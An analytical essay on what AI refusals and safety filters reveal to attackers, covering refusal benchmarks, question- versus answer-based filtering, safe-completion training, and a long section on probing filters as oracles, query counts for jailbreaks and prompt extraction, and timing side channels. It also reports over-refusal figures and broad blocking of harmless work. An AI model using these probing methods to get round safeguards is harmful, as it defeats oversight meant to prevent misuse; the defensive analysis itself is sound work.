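No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how much a model's refusals reveal about which dangerous answer is true. Fairoze and colleagues and Holtzman and West measured leaks of secrets in a model's context, where an instruction tells the model what to protect. Rager and colleagues mapped the subjects a model refuses, but their maps don't show which answer is right. Kaneko and Baldwin calculate how much information replies leak to an attacker, but they treat whether the model will refuse as something the attacker wants to predict, not as a clue to the answer.

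Some evidence suggests that refused information affects a model's other answers. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on models' internal activations. The probes could recover much of the information that the models refused to give but a jailbreak would extract. The probes' predictions also correlated with the models' answers when they compared two items. A model that refuses to state a fact may therefore still use it when comparing options. This makes the worry about partial answers more plausible, but it doesn't show that the refusals themselves depend on the fact.

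The closest data on refusals come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that described the same task and differed mainly in the target protein. The benign target was an ordinary human protein. The borderline target came from an organism that must be handled in a high-security laboratory or that the World Health Organization has made a priority. The dual-use target was a toxin or came from an organism in one of the highest official risk categories.

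The last two columns of the table are for an attacker who has four equally likely candidates, exactly one of which is as dangerous as a dual-use target. They give the probability, calculated from the refusal rates, that a refused candidate is the dangerous one.

| Model | Refused dual-use | Refused borderline | Refused benign | Probability if the other three are benign | Probability if the other three are borderline |
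| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 91.5% | 33.3% | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 51.9% | 57.9% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% | 76.6% | 30% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 97.0% | 91.5% | 26% | 25% |

Weidener and colleagues rate Grok 4.20 as the best model at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and criticise Opus 4.7 for refusing far more harmless research than Opus 4.6 while catching no more dangerous prompts. Their reasoning is sound if the aim is to help researchers. But the better a model separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones, the more its refusals reveal, so by this calculation Grok's refusals would reveal the most and Kimi's almost nothing. The trade-off persists among models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous prompts. The project's online tracker, *RefusalBench*, lists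 nine of these, which refuse between 3% and 91% of benign prompts.

The last column is probably closer to the attacker's situation, because a model is likely to treat three ineffective methods of causing harm as borderline rather than benign. If so, no model in the table raises the probability above 36%.

Partial answers are harder to interpret than refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 6% of dual-use prompts outright but gave hedged, incomplete answers to 64%. Across all the models, though, partial or evasive replies were slightly less common for dual-use prompts (13.5%) than for benign ones (18%), because stricter models refused dual-use prompts outright instead. Nine models often hedged on dual-use prompts but seldom refused them, and only 175 of their 540 partial answers cited safety, misuse or biosecurity. An attacker would therefore need to know how a particular model usually responds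 before treating a hedge as a sign of danger.

RefusalBench compares more and less dangerous subjects, not right and wrong answers about one subject, so it still doesn't test the original worry. For a simple, direct test, researchers could take multiple-choice questions with known answers, ask a model about each option separately in the same words, and compare how often it refused the right and wrong options. About 200 options of each kind would be enough to tell a refusal rate of 90% from one of 80%. They could publish the average rates without revealing the questions.

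### Why might a refusal mislead the attacker?

A model or filter may refuse all four candidates because they concern the same subject, in which case the refusals would not show which one is right. Anthropic's models gave safety policy as the main reason for 2,218 of their 2,223 refusals in RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use a few standard refusals rather than reasoning about each case. In *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), systems that refused more routine biology tasks also refused more tasks that conceal a hazard. Most of those systems' refusals came from the provider's safety filter, not from the model.

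Wording also affects whether models refuse. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), which tested how models respond to people with eating disorders, found that refusals depended on the kind of request and what the user disclosed, as well as on the request's risk. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but every benign prompt about making a protein more stable. An attacker can avoid some of this variation by asking the same question about each candidate. But the candidates have different names, and a model may refuse the one that sounds worst, whether or not it works.

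A model's refusals also can't single out the working candidate if the model can't identify it. Suppose the first model in the four-candidate example can identify the working candidate in only half of such questions, and refuses each candidate 20% of the time in the other half. A refusal then raises a candidate's probability to 48% instead of 60%. A model can also refuse because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and unless it gives its reason, an outsider may not be able to tell this from a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two kinds of refusal share part of the same internal mechanism, though each also has its own features.

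Even an accurate signal may only confirm what the attacker could find in public. RefusalBench took its danger categories from official lists and public databases that anyone could look up. Anthropic argues that tests of whether AI helps someone plan a biological attack should compare it with the most accessible alternative, the internet. The leakage score allows the same comparison if *p*₀ includes what a search would reveal. If the search had made the attacker 90% sure of C, a refusal from the first model would raise this to 98% and leak only 0.11 bits. A refusal would be more useful to the attacker where public sources disagree, because several candidates would still be plausible.

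Some dangerous subjects rarely prompt a refusal. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 398 hazardous biology prompts and found one theme on which most models answered every question. They did not name the theme, for safety reasons. An attacker who assumed a candidate was harmless because a model answered would be wrong about this theme.

The attacker's estimates can also go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's rate had stayed about the same.

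An attacker may not need to interpret refusals if another model will answer the question. The most permissive model in the BioTIER tests answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. However, Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether its answers were correct. An attacker who couldn't check them either would still find a better model's refusals useful.

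## Should a language model refuse by question or by answer?

Suppose an attacker wants to find out which of four methods works. The model's refusals can't help if it would refuse the same questions whichever method worked. A simulatable auditor protects a database this way because it decides whether to refuse each query without using the hidden answer, so the attacker could predict every decision. For a language model, the equivalent test is whether someone without the hazardous knowledge could predict every refusal from the question, the conversation so far and the public rules. Kenthapadi and colleagues designed simulatability for databases, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation.

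A rule that forbids discussing any way of making a particular weapon passes the test, because anyone who has read it can predict that the model will refuse to discuss methods A, B, C and D, even without knowing that only C works. A rule that forbids replies that would help someone make the weapon does not pass, because only a person who already knows that C works can tell which of the four replies would help.

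The database method also suggests a rule between these two. Before discussing C, the system would consider what it would honestly say if C worked and if it didn't, and refuse if either reply would be dangerous. It would refuse to discuss A, B and D for the same reason, but it could still answer a question about the weapon's history, where no possible answer would do harm. This is only a sketch, and someone would still have to decide which answers count as possible.

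### Which designs use the answer?

| Design | What the decision depends on | Does it use the model's answer? | What a refusal could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic rule | The subject of the question | No | That the subject is restricted |
| Input filter | The user's message | Not directly | What the filter's makers consider dangerous |
| Output filter | The reply as the model writes it | Yes | That the reply contained something harmful, and roughly where |
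| Safe completion | What a full reply would contain | Yes | Which details the model held back |

The broad block on biology and chemistry that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 came close to a topic rule. The system told users each time it passed a question to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so someone who asked about all four methods would probably have seen four identical notices. But this protects only the information Fable 5 could provide. Opus 4.8 then handles the questions, and Anthropic has long blocked only a narrow set of weapons questions on its other models. If Opus 4.8 explained A, B and D but refused to discuss C, the attacker would learn whatever Opus 4.8 could reveal about the four methods.

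An input filter can apply a topic rule, but developers usually want finer distinctions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter that returns a verdict, the policy category behind it and a confidence score. A developer can then block an obvious request for help with a cyberattack and send an uncertain one for human review. These details help the developer find mistakes, but a user who could see them would learn more from each refusal than from a fixed notice.

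A decision based only on the question can still depend on facts the user doesn't know. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening 844 biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, so a refusal roughly doubled the odds that a sequence was a toxin. A user who had put the chance at 10% could raise that estimate to about 20%. The sequence was part of the question, but a user who couldn't interpret it couldn't have predicted the refusal.

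That signal is weak, and some refusals are mistakes. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused to engage and rejected only one sequence. That sequence was harmless, but the model mistook two valid letters in it for errors.

Output filters base the refusal on the answer itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one in which classifiers monitor the model's internal activations as it replies. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen. A separate check then determines whether the content is harmful and, if so, blocks the rest. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the reply resumes if the check clears it.

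A user who notices the pause can learn something even when the reply continues. Suppose the system stops a reply about a working method 80% of the time, pauses and resumes 10% of the time, and doesn't pause in the other 10%. For a method that doesn't work, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. If C starts with a 25% chance of being the working method, a stopped reply raises the chance to 73%. If the reply pauses and then resumes, the chance falls to 10%, because the second check has cleared the content.

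These figures depend on the model being able to tell the methods apart. If it wrote equally detailed instructions for all four, the filter would probably stop all four replies.

Filters that read activations blur the distinction between question and answer. SC Media reports that Fable 5's cybersecurity filter also starts by screening activations. Shrivastava and Holtzman showed that activations can contain information that a model refuses to give. A filter might therefore react to a fact the model has recalled before the model writes anything.

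### How do safe completions work?

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training the model itself to judge the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for it with two questions about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Answering either one required the same technical details, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to refuse based on the user's apparent intent, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence.

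Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to reason about a written safety policy and choose one of three responses. It answers harmless questions fully, gives only general guidance where the policy restricts the details, and refuses if it can't safely help with any part. A refusal should include a brief reason and suggest alternatives.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and training strengthens those that earn high rewards. One grading model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety, another does the same for helpfulness, and the reward is the two scores multiplied together. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A blunt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that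 scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal behaviour to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse requests for anything that resembled instructions for wrongdoing. The decision now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate. It must still refuse on the basis of the question alone if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

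Safe-completion training did better than refusal training when OpenAI compared two versions of one model that were intended to differ only in their safety training. On prompts about illegal behaviour from real ChatGPT traffic, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions were about equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

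The new models' unsafe replies were also less harmful. In the biology tests, OpenAI's graders judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not account for the whole improvement. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

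Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether the partial answers reveal which dangerous answer is right, but the policy suggests a way this could happen. A method that doesn't work does little to lower the barrier to harm, so a model that applied the policy perfectly might discuss A, B and D freely but give only general remarks about C, the method that works. However, the policy also restricts troubleshooting, so a strict model might refuse to explain why the other methods fail. In practice, the grading models may be unable to identify which method works, and they could penalise any reply that looks like usable instructions.

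The wording of a partial answer can reveal more. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5 declined the fireworks question and listed the kinds of detail it was leaving out. The user had asked for those details by name, so the list revealed nothing new, but listing details the user hadn't mentioned would be more informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead proposes preserving the boundary between refusing and answering while making refusals more explanatory and constructive. If the explanation depended only on the general subject, it would be the same for all four methods and wouldn't help the attacker.

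### What do broad rules cost?

Fable 5's launch shows the drawback of avoiding fine distinctions. Its filters covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and Anthropic expected them to catch harmless requests. An executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic feared that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous biological research, and it no longer trusted its older, narrow filter to prevent this.

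Anthropic's figure is that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief treats this as a 5% false-positive rate and says testing showed far more false alarms. Questions containing terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the reference numbers for known security flaws), frequently went to the older model. Both can be true, because Anthropic's figure counts every session in which a filter triggered, rightly or wrongly, and averages security work with everything else people do. A specialist could therefore trigger the filters constantly even if most users never noticed them.

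Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June to comply with US export controls, so few people experienced these filters for long that month. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that this filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

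Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Because of the margin, a trick that gets someone slightly past the filter usually unlocks only harmless material. Like extra denials in a database, the margin also makes each refusal weaker evidence of danger, an effect Anthropic doesn't mention.

Visible refusals can also push a developer towards broader rules, because a narrow rule seems easier to operate when users can't see it. When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's help with building language models, it estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The company later said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner with very few false positives.

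Over-refusal is easier to measure when a developer tests the model without its filters. The table, based on GPT-5.6's system card, gives results from OpenAI's biology tests.

| Model | Unsafe replies to the most severe prompts | Unsafe replies to dual-use prompts | Needless refusals of harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
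| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave the fewest unsafe replies but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly eliminated needless refusals but gave modestly more unsafe replies. It did much better than GPT-5.2 on both severe and harmless prompts, so reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other. These figures exclude OpenAI's separate filters, which became stricter in the same release. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users can retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

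A developer can also make a question-based filter more precise without using the answer. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a filter on lists of both harmful and harmless topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the harmless list improved the filter's robustness by over 40%. The list probably helped because it taught the filter where the boundary between them lay. In preliminary experiments, adding topics the filter had wrongly blocked also reduced false positives.

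Another way to lose fewer useful answers to refusals is to check who is asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, one for general use and one, called Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Anthropic had already given selected cybersecurity organisations access to the earlier Mythos 5 with some restrictions removed. If access depends only on who is asking, users can learn their own status from a refusal, but not which answer is right. Researchers without approval still don't get the answers.

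### Can a rule about questions contain the answer?

The comparison with databases fails on what the rule writers need to know. The designer of a simulatable auditor can write its program without seeing the data, but hazard rules need experts who know which substances, methods and mistakes matter. A rule can therefore contain their knowledge even if the filter never looks at an answer.

Suppose experts know that only C works. They could tell the filter to block questions about all four methods, or only questions about C, which would inconvenience honest users less. Both rules depend only on the question, but the second reveals to an attacker that C works. Similarly, an auditor could refuse questions about Ms Lee's salary without looking at the data, but the refusal would still reveal something about her salary if the person who wrote the rule had looked at all the salaries and found only hers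 unusual.

A better test is whether the experts would have written the same rule if A had worked. If they would have blocked all four methods either way, a refusal doesn't reveal which one works. But if they would have blocked A instead of C, the rule depends on the answer.

Experts have contributed to the filters that companies now use. Anthropic consulted specialists inside and outside the company when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology filter. OpenAI worked with outside experts on a framework for how someone might acquire or modify a known virus, and on scenarios for new kinds of biological threat. It keeps the scenarios private because they could be hazardous, but used them to develop six tasks for testing its defences. In an early test, the defences caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers wrote while attempting those tasks.

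Outsiders can't fully predict a model's refusals without reading the scenarios that shape them. OpenAI's public policy may say that the model won't help with dangerous biology, but a filter developed with private examples could draw finer distinctions within the subject. The problem is greatest when the experts know official secrets, as with the filter for nuclear weapons questions that Anthropic developed with the US government.

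Publishing the rules makes refusals easier to predict, but it also reveals whatever the rules contain. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published a detailed list in four categories. It intends Fable 5's filters to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that has legitimate uses, such as developing exploits. The filters also block a large share of low-risk security work as a safety margin, but Anthropic doesn't intend them to block ordinary tasks such as debugging. Most of the list is standard terms that any security student would know, so publishing it reveals little.

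One rule does depend on the answer. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, but it doesn't aim to block every search for flaws, so whether the rule covers a search depends on which flaws the program contains. Suppose a user has checked a program with several other models, which found nothing, and thinks there is a 2% chance that it contains a serious hidden flaw. If a filter blocked 90% of searches that would find such a flaw and 5% of the others, a block would raise that probability to 27%.

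The safety margin reduces this leak. If the filter also blocked half of the searches with nothing serious to find, a block would raise the probability only to 3.5%. The user would learn almost nothing from the refusal, but half of the people checking sound programs would lose Fable 5's help.

Some refusals are unpredictable for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it believes may be under 18, and it has tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. Users can't calculate these assessments themselves, so they can't predict the resulting refusals.

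### When is it better to judge the answer?

Judging the answer works best against dangerous requests in innocent wording. Judging the fireworks questions by apparent intent is weak because a user who got a refusal could have reworded the question neutrally. A strict topic rule would have caught both versions, but it would also have blocked professional display operators asking general safety questions. A system that examines the reply can withhold the technical details from both users and still explain the regulations.

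Refusing by answer doesn't help when honest and malicious users need the same information. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. A system that examined only the reply couldn't tell whether instructions for growing the pathogen were meant for a vaccine or a weapon. The developer would have to consider who was asking, or withhold the instructions from everyone.

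Training a model to judge its own answers also doesn't make it reliable enough to use without other safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, without the safeguards in OpenAI's API, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its replies. This is a reason to add an output filter, which can catch harmful details in a reply to a question that looked harmless.

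Whether an output filter's extra protection is worth the information its refusals may reveal depends on what the attacker lacks. Suppose careful wording gets dangerous questions past an input filter 30% of the time, and the filter otherwise refuses questions about any of the four methods. An output filter misses only 5% of dangerous replies, but its refusals always identify C as the method that works. An attacker who needs instructions for C gets them 30% of the time with the input filter and 5% of the time with the output filter. Another attacker can already carry out all four methods and only needs to know which one works. The output filter always reveals this. The input filter reveals it 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the attacker to guess among the four, so they succeed 47.5% of the time overall.

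OpenAI thinks that an attacker trying to cause severe biological harm would probably need repeated, tailored help with troubleshooting over many steps. If so, most attackers need instructions, and judging the answer protects against them better than a broad rule about questions, while blocking fewer honest questions. A broad rule makes more sense against an expert who lacks a single fact. OpenAI's threat model includes both novices and experts, so a developer may need broad rules for a few subjects even if it judges the answer for everything else.

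## How much does each block decision teach someone probing a filter?

Anyone who can send messages to a filter can test it to learn the boundary between what it blocks and what it lets through, whether it judges the question or the answer. Someone who knows the boundary can try to word a harmful request so that it falls just on the permitted side. Security researchers call a system an oracle if outsiders can work out a hidden rule or value by choosing inputs and watching how the system responds. A filter that only blocks or passes each message is an oracle that returns at most one bit per attempt.

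### Finding a hidden line by halving

Suppose a mail filter blocks attachments over a secret limit, which could be any whole number of megabytes from 1 to 1,000. An attacker sends a 501-megabyte attachment. If the filter blocks it, the limit is 500 or less, and if it gets through, the limit is at least 501. The attacker can keep halving the range, as in the search through the eight files, and ten attempts are always enough because ten halvings can distinguish 1,024 possible limits.

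Filters that classify language are much harder to learn. Messages differ in subject, wording, stated purpose and much else, so an attacker can't narrow the search by repeatedly halving a single scale. If a filter checked whether each of 20 features was present, there would be about a million combinations, and an attacker would have to test every one if the filter's decisions followed no pattern. Real filters follow patterns because their makers want similar messages treated alike, so an attacker needs far fewer tests.

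An inconsistent filter also slows the attacker down. If the mail filter erred at random 10% of the time, each reaction would reveal at most 0.53 bits, and finding the limit would take roughly 19 attempts or more. If it erred 30% of the time, finding the limit would take at least 84.

The attacker also has to get close to the boundary before halving helps. Anthropic's filter refuses about one request in two thousand, so its response to an ordinary request is almost certain in advance and gives about 0.006 bits on average. The attacker learns more from requests that the filter could plausibly either refuse or allow.

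Most attackers, however, need only one harmful message that gets through, not the whole boundary. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek proved that, for spam filters that add up a score for each word, a spammer can find a message that passes and is close to the one they wanted to send in a manageable number of tests. In experiments, spammers who could test the filter needed to add only 30 ordinary words to get half of their blocked messages through, while those who couldn't test it needed up to 150. Probing has since defeated filters that AI companies had deployed.

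### Error messages that broke encryption

The best-known oracles of this kind were web servers. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher described an attack on the encryption that protected web connections. A server returned an error when a decrypted message didn't have the expected format. An attacker who had recorded someone else's encrypted message could send the server altered copies and note which ones caused the error. About a million attempts were enough to recover the message, although the server never disclosed any of it directly.

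Serge Vaudenay found a similar weakness in another common method in 2002. His attack took an average of about 128 attempts for each byte, which has 256 possible values. Halving the possibilities with each attempt would have taken eight, but only one guess in 256 produced a valid format, so the attacker had to try the values one at a time, like the visitor who asks about single files.

The obvious repair, returning the same error whatever had gone wrong, was not enough. In 2003 Vaudenay and others showed that servers took slightly longer to respond to some failures than to others, so an attacker could still tell them apart by timing the responses.

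### How many attempts does an attacker need?

Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proposed a general formula for attacks on language models. The number of queries an attacker needs is at least

log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T).

The target *T* is what the attacker wants to find out, such as the text of a hidden system prompt or whether an attack will work. *Z* is everything the attacker can observe after one query. I(Z;T), the mutual information between them, is the average number of bits that one observation reveals about the target. ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept.

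If the attacker accepts a 1% chance of failure, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. The attacker then needs at least 665 queries if the system leaks 0.01 bits per query, and at least 67 if it leaks 0.1 bits. Doubling the leak halves the minimum, but cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% raises it by only half.

The formula doesn't always give a true minimum. If the target is a yes-or-no fact and one reply settles it beyond doubt, the attacker needs one query, but the formula gives seven. That figure assumes the attacker must collect 6.6 bits, while a yes-or-no fact holds at most one. At a 1% chance of failure, the proof works for targets with at least a little over 200 equally likely values. For the attachment limit, which has 1,000 possible values, the formula gives seven attempts, below the ten that halving takes. For yes-or-no targets, the formula is better treated as a rule about scale, meaning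 that the attacker needs fewer queries when each reply leaks more.

Experiments on seven models from 2024 and 2025 supported that rule. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, get past safety training, or recover text that a model had unlearned. Kaneko and Baldwin reported that an attacker who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Showing the probabilities behind each word cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Making the models' output less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed.

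The rule held only for attackers who used each reply to choose the next query. Attackers who kept paraphrasing the same request regardless of the replies needed far more queries, and seeing more information didn't help them in the same way.

These figures come from attacks on the models themselves, so a thousand queries is not an estimate for a separate filter. A bare block gives an attacker less information than a written answer does. The amount of information leaked was also hard to measure, and the estimation methods tend to underestimate it.

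### What do deployed filters show?

Anthropic's filters used to refuse requests without giving a reason, according to the September 2025 version of its developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*. By November 2026, a refusal came with a short explanation and one of five policy categories, or no category if none fitted, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. These six possible category results add at most 2.6 bits to a block, and usually much less. For example, someone deliberately testing the cybersecurity filter learns little from being told that the request was about cybersecurity.

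The format of a refusal may be more useful to an attacker than the block decision itself. According to Anthropic's current guide, a filter's refusal carries a special code, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. An attacker who uses the API can therefore always tell which of the two defences to try to get past.

A severity rating reveals more than a category does. Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* describes a service that can rate each message as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If rewording a message lowers its rating from high to medium, an attacker can see the progress even though the filter blocked both versions. With a bare block, the two attempts would have looked the same. Developers can hide the ratings from their own users, but an attacker can sign up as a developer.

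OpenAI has moved towards vaguer messages in its apps. Its help page for GPT-5.6 gives the wording "This content can't be shown" and describes notices that mention cybersecurity or biological risk as an older style. According to OpenAI's developer guidance, the API can still return an error code, cyber_policy, that identifies the subject.

### Can timing reveal a refusal?

As with the web servers, a uniform message doesn't help if something else reveals the decision. Song, Cao and colleagues (November 2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a stranger can sometimes detect a refusal without seeing any messages. The attacker rents one graphics processor in a server where another customer runs a language model on a second processor, and repeatedly times reads of their own memory. Both processors use the same route to the server's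 main memory, so these reads slow down very slightly while the other customer's model is writing a reply. The length of the slowdown roughly indicates the length of the reply, and a short reply suggests a refusal.

The attack worked well on only one of the four models. Each score below is the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the attacker identified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

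| Model | Parameters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 95.5% in one run of 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 65% and 82% in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Two runs failed; a third was no better than guessing |
| Mistral | 7 billion | No signal |

Most failed runs came from errors in splitting the timing record into separate replies. Mistral gave no signal because it refused only 2 of 22 rule-breaking requests and answered the rest at full length. The method also needs a model that writes to main memory steadily. On a standard commercial setup, which writes in short bursts, Song and colleagues couldn't even tell when the model was active. Putting the two customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

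This attack threatens the privacy of the person asking more than it threatens the filter. The neighbour learns that the model refused somebody's request, but not what the request was. A person probing a filter already sees their own refusals, so timing helps them only when the reply doesn't show what the filter did. For example, if Anthropic's filter blocks a request and a second model answers it, the wait for the first words includes the time spent on the blocked attempt.

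Eavesdroppers on a network have a similar opportunity. Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise conversations about one subject, the legality of money laundering, from the size and timing of encrypted data. The classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure of accuracy for many language models. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service now add text of random length to each piece of a reply, which makes the sizes less revealing. The research didn't cover refusals, but a refusal with fixed wording always has the same length, which could make it easier for an eavesdropper to recognise unless the company adds similar padding.

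### Which defences slow a prober down?

A uniform refusal with no reason reveals only that the filter blocked the message. An attacker can't watch a severity rating fall, but can still use halving, which requires only knowing whether each message was blocked. Hiding reasons is therefore a modest defence when a filter decides immediately and lets people try as often as they like.

Delaying the consequences can hide more from an attacker, who no longer knows which attempt caused them. Suppose a company let every message through, reviewed each account once a week, and closed any that had sent a prohibited message. An attacker who had sent 50 test messages would learn only whether at least one of them was prohibited. But all 50 would get through. Delay therefore works better for stopping fraud that takes many messages than for withholding information that is dangerous the first time someone reads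 it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes both immediate and delayed action for GPT-5 and later models. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access. The warning is fair to a developer whose customers have misbehaved, but an attacker also learns from it that the recent attempts were too obvious.

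Limits per account reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed 279,000 attacks from an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Players see how the defences react and adjust their next attempt, so testing a filter on a fixed list of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Pfister and colleagues found that defences do better when they use earlier messages in the session, for instance by limiting how many times a user can trigger the filter.

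If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ending the session after three blocks reduces that chance to 3%. The effect on honest users depends on how often their work triggers the filter. Someone whose harmless requests trigger it one time in 200 has a 0.2% chance of being cut off within 50 requests, while a security specialist who triggers it one time in ten has an 89% chance.

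An attacker can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. OpenAI asks developers to give each user a stable identifier and to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters refuse before the model writes anything, which makes probing cost money. It charges for these refusals when they concern biology, the development of competing models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity refusals at that stage are free, which spares honest specialists the charge but makes that filter cheaper to test.

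A company could instead look for the pattern that halving produces, a run of similar messages with about half of them blocked. But honest users produce shorter runs of the same kind. OpenAI advises people whose request is permitted to try again with a narrower scope, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests that editing the message often helps. A detector therefore has to allow more attempts than an honest person would make, and an attacker who needs only ten may finish before it responds. Comparing messages across accounts would catch more attackers, but a shared record of submissions can reveal what other users have sent, as it did with image classifiers.

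After an account sends many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may run its extra checks for a while on everything the account sends to the two GPT-5.6 models that use them, even on unrelated subjects. The user can then no longer tell from the resulting delay which request looked suspicious, but can tell that the account is under extra scrutiny.

### What do honest users need to know?

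A person whose request is refused by mistake needs to know the cause, which may not be anything they wrote. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 also check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. If someone asks for a summary of a document, one paragraph in it can trigger a block. If they aren't told why, they might keep rewording a harmless request, and the company's systems might then mistake them for an attacker.

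Users also need a way to contest the decision. In OpenAI's apps, they can mark a response as bad, but this doesn't immediately lift the extra checks on their account. If the system repeatedly blocks harmless or authorised work, they can send the support team the exact message, the time and the request's reference number. People who reach OpenAI's models through another company's product can be worse off, because OpenAI can completely block a person's identifier if it is highly confident that they broke its rules, and it says it cannot currently unblock one.

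Telling users the category of a block seems worth the little it reveals, because it helps confused people much more than it helps someone who chose the subject on purpose. A severity rating is harder to justify outside a developer's own testing. More detailed reasons are safer in an appeal, where someone probing the filter might have to wait a day for a person to answer each question. Finding even the attachment limit this way would take ten days and leave ten messages in the support team's records. A company that verifies users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for approved cybersecurity specialists, could also explain a block fully to a hospital's security team without giving the same explanation to everyone who tests the filter.

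## Is it dangerous to publish lists of hazards?

Someone who can read the list of what a filter blocks does not need to probe the filter. Such lists exist for pathogens, weapons technology and military secrets as well as for questions to AI systems, and many are public. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

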